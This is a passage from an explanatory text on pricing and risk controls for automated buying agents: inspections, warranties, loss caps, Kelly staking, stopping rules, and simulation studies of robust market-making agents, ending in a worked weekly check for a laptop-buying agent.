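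Inspection takes time as well as money. It deters owners who know of a fault, but the delay also deters owners in a hurry, who would have accepted the largest discounts. In the housing model, an instant buyer that took ten days longer lost most of its market share. Opendoor said on its call that its approach is to have AI build a profile of each home's condition from video and audio recorded in its app, then check the profile with a standard inspection.

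A warranty makes the seller repay part of the price if a specified fault appears. If one laptop in ten has a hidden fault that costs $100, the average cost is $10 per laptop. A buyer that can collect on 70% of claims reduces this to $3, plus the expense of collecting. But sellers who plan to disappear don't mind signing a warranty, while honest owners who are unsure of their laptop's condition may refuse. Holding back part of the payment for a month discourages the dishonest sellers, but also drives away people who need all the money now. A warranty against faults doesn't protect the buyer if the whole market falls.

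Payment that depends on the resale price does protect against a falling market. In the earlier example of a $300,000 house, the company kept only a 3% fee on the resale price. If the price falls by 3%, that fee shrinks by $270, whereas a company that had bought the house outright would lose $9,000. Opendoor (2026) says its version, "Cash Now, More Later", puts much less of its capital at risk per home. But sellers accept a smaller discount because their price is no longer certain, and the company loses sellers who need the full sum at once.

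Quotes that expire quickly give the seller a less valuable free option. Suppose a laptop's price typically moves by 1% in a week, and today's offer equals the least its owner would take. An owner who waits until the offer expires, and accepts only if the market has fallen, gains on average 0.4% of the laptop's value from a one-week offer and 0.8% from a four-week one, or $1.60 and $3.20 on a $400 laptop. Short deadlines put off owners who want to compare offers, but also careful people who need time to decide. A short deadline also doesn't protect the agent if the price moves between acceptance and payment, as it did for Zillow. To cover that period, the agent needs a contract that adjusts the price at completion, for example in line with a local price index, which again makes the offer less certain.

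### Limiting what is at risk

An agent can lose a great deal before resale results reveal a mistake:

money lost before feedback = deals per week × weeks of delay × price × loss rate.

A company that buys 100 homes a week for $300,000 each and waits 13 weeks for the first resales spends $390 million before it sees any results. If it loses 3% on each home, its losses on those purchases total $11.7 million. Opendoor signed more than 6,900 purchase contracts in the second quarter of 2026. If every contract led to a purchase at this example's price and loss rate, the loss would be about $62 million.

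Acting on an earlier signal reduces the delay. If the company stops buying after two weeks because of its acceptance rate, it loses $1.8 million instead of $11.7 million.

A cap on the number of homes owned limits losses even if no alarm goes off. To set it, the operator decides how much it can afford to lose and divides that by the loss per home in a bad case. A company that can afford to lose $6 million, and thinks prices could fall by 10%, should own at most 200 of these homes at once, which is two weeks' purchases. Using the 3% loss would allow 667 homes. The cap has to be based on the bad case because a fall in prices affects all the homes together. For the same reason, separate caps for each city and type of home make sense.

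Buying in stages lets a company find out for less money whether its purchases are profitable. Suppose profits on individual homes vary independently with a standard deviation of 8%. If the company starts with 10 homes a week for 13 weeks, the average profit on those 130 homes will have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a 3% loss, which would have cost $1.2 million by then. Buying ten times as many homes would reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points, which is more precision than the company needs, and would increase the loss to $11.7 million. However, buying in stages slows the company's growth, and the pilot shows only how the company does in the market conditions of those months.

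### How much to stake on an uncertain profit

The Kelly rule, introduced with the betting agents, also applies to batches of purchases. For small gains and losses, a bankroll grows on each batch by about

fμ − f²s²/2,

where f is the share of the bankroll staked, μ is the batch's average profit and s is the standard deviation of that profit. Growth is fastest when f = μ/s². If μ is 1% and s is 10%, the agent should stake everything, and its money grows by 0.5% per batch.

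The rule assumes that the agent knows μ. If the true average profit is only 0.5%, staking everything produces no growth. Half of the Kelly stake produces 0.125% per batch, the most any stake can produce. If the original estimate was right, the half stake still produces 0.375%, three-quarters of the maximum. Gamblers and investors call this approach fractional Kelly.

A smaller stake reduces the loss on a purchase that loses money on average, but can't make it profitable. If the true μ is −1%, the full stake shrinks the bankroll by 1.5% per batch and the half stake by about 0.6%. Adverse selection can make μ negative, so the agent has to estimate μ from the deals that sellers accept before it decides how much to stake.

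### Stopping rules and volume targets

A target for the number of purchases can undo all of these limits. Bond dealers have a similar target, the hit ratio, the share of client requests they win. *Bond Market Making with a Hit-Ratio Target* (2026) notes that a dealer has to quote prices good enough to win business without destroying its margin or collecting bonds it doesn't want.

In the acceptance model, a manager who insists on 50% acceptance after σ has risen to 8 forces the margin down to 5. The agent then loses $69 per 100 offers, whereas the best margin would have earned it $13. Zillow's shareholders alleged the same kind of pressure.

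The operator should therefore write the stopping rule before buying starts and give control of it to someone whose pay doesn't depend on volume. If the buyer is a software agent, the payment system can enforce the rule, so that neither the pricing program nor a manager chasing a target can raise the limit. Permission to spend can also expire every week unless new sale prices have arrived, so that the agent stops buying if its data feed fails.

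### Trading agents trained for hostile markets

Researchers have also tried to make trading programs cautious by training them in simulated markets that change or work against them. So far, the results come only from simulations, and none of the simulated customers has private information about the asset's value.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, trained dealers against an adversary, a second program that chose market conditions to minimize the dealer's profit. The adversary controlled the price trend, how often orders arrived, and how sharply a wider quote reduced trading. When tested in a calm market with no trend, a dealer trained in that market made an average profit of 66.8 with a standard deviation of 11.3, while one trained against the full adversary made 57.7 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Training against the adversary lowered average profit by 14%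 but made profits much steadier, raising the ratio of average profit to standard deviation (the Sharpe ratio) from 5.9 to 16.5.

A simpler change achieved most of this. With a small penalty during training for holding a large position, the calm-market dealer made 64.6 with a Sharpe ratio of 14.6. The penalty reduced average profit by only 3%.

Wang and colleagues also let some dealers stop quoting, or quote on only one side. This option raised the Sharpe ratio of dealers trained against the full adversary only from 16.5 to 16.6, and in every test the dealers kept quoting on both sides more than 96% of the time. The researchers suggest that each trade was too small to be dangerous. The dealers also saw only the time and their own holdings, so they had no direct way to tell when quoting was risky.

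Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, simulated an exchange where the balance between buyers and sellers changes without warning. In each period, the chance that the next market order is a purchase is between 20% and 80%, and periods last 60 orders on average. Profits were scaled so that a dealer trained and tested in a steady market averaged 100. In the changing market, that dealer averaged −39. Another dealer, trained in the changing market and given an estimate of the current balance and a measure of its own exposure, made 37.

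The losing dealer had a cap of 8 units on its position. It kept reaching the cap and losing money there, which shows why a limit on holdings also needs a rule for when to stop trading. Moret and Lillo introduced the new dealer's training and extra information together, so the results don't separate their effects. Further training that concentrated on the new dealer's worst scenarios raised its average profit by 14% in one stress test and 17% in another, but part of that gain came from training for longer. With the same amount of extra training, concentrating on the worst scenarios beat sampling scenarios evenly by 9% and 7%. The profits exclude trading fees and the cost of closing the final position.

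*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) models a market in which each trade can make further trades more likely for a while (Hawkes order flow) and can move the price against the dealer, as an informed customer's trade would. Yang and Xu show that, for a single step, the dealer's best response is to add the whole expected move to its quote. With their standard settings and a price impact of 0.6, the dealer keeps the same profit per trade but makes 59% fewer trades.

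They compared four dealers in 19 test markets, using the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. The table shows four of those markets.

| Test market | Trained in the calm market | Trained in random markets | Trained against an adversary | Stronger adversary, plus memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3.9 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Steady price fall | 9.0 | 15.2 | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Clustered orders | 7.4 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 24.5 |
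| Several stresses at once | −4.9 | −1.4 | 4.5 | 10.7 |

The new dealer, in the last column, also had a memory that let it process recent events in order. It beat the older adversarial method in all 19 markets and random training in 18. Without the memory, adversarial training beat random training in only 9. Yang and Xu didn't test random training with the memory, so the memory may explain more of the improvement than the adversary does.

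Their calm-market result also needs caution. The new dealer averaged 27.0 there, against 15.0 for the dealer trained in that market. A dealer that had fully learned the calm market should have been hard to beat in it, so the gap suggests that the baseline hadn't finished learning or that its design held it back. Wang and colleagues' 14% is a more believable estimate of the performance lost to robustness than this result, which shows no loss.

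### A check before committing money

Suppose an agent will make 500 offers this week on laptops worth about $400 each, or $200,000 in total. When its prices are fresh, σ is 5%, d is 5% and the model has no bias. The agent's current margin is 5%. Appraisals cost 80 cents per laptop, or $400 in total.

The check starts with the age of the agent's prices, which it last updated nine weeks ago. Prices typically move by 1% in a week, so they may have moved by about 3% in either direction since then. Combining this with the usual 5% error gives a spread of √(5² + 3²), or 5.8%. At that spread, the agent can expect to lose about $50 this week if it keeps its margin at 5%, or to make about $380 if it raises the margin to 8.1%.

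The agent's third option is to buy current prices from a data service for $100. With these prices, the spread returns to 5% and the expected profit rises by about $370 to about $750, or $650 after the fee. The gain exceeds the fee, so the agent buys the data.

The agent also checks its exposure. At the best margin it would buy about 190 laptops a week, and each takes six weeks to resell, so it would hold about $456,000 worth. A 10% fall in prices would cost $46,000, which is within the operator's $50,000 limit, so the plan can go ahead. With a limit of $25,000, the agent would have to make about half as many offers, however profitable each one looked.

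The final decision depends on the new prices, a few random inspections and the latest results from its randomly varied margins. Margins in the table are relative to the old estimates, and profits exclude the $100 fee.

| What the agent finds | Best margin | Expected profit this week | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.5% | $750 | Proceed |
| Prices have fallen by 3% | 9.5% | $720 | Reprice |
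| σ has risen to 8% | 13.7% | −$140 | Inspect every laptop, or stop |
| d has fallen to 2% | 12.7% | −$390 | Stop |

If σ has risen, the agent can buy more information. Inspections that bring σ down to 3% would raise the week's profit to about $2,400 before inspection costs, so they are worth buying at less than about $4.75 per laptop. If d has fallen, better information about the laptops is much less useful because sellers are offering little discount. An agent that can't find out the current price level or the seller's discount should also stop, because it can't calculate a safe margin.

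This caution forfeits good deals, and in the acceptance model it forfeits the best ones. Raising the margin from 5 to 6.5 in the base case loses 12 purchases per 100 offers, which would have earned about $4.25 each, or about $50 in total. But the agent also pays $1.50 less for each of the remaining 38 purchases, which saves about $57.

Being too cautious usually costs an agent less than not being cautious enough. A margin 5 points wider than the best one reduces the profit per 100 offers from $58 to $26, while one 5 points narrower turns it into a loss of $42. Refusing every deal gives up at most $58, but losses from overpaying have no such limit.

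The same comparison applies to stopping. A needless one-week stop costs the laptop agent about $750. If d falls to 2% and the agent keeps buying at a margin of 6.5%, it loses about $670 a week, or about $4,000 in the six weeks before the first resales. Stopping needlessly for five weeks therefore costs slightly less than missing one such change. If a rule causes ten weeks of needless stopping for every real change it catches, it costs $7,500 to save $4,000, and the operator should make it less sensitive.
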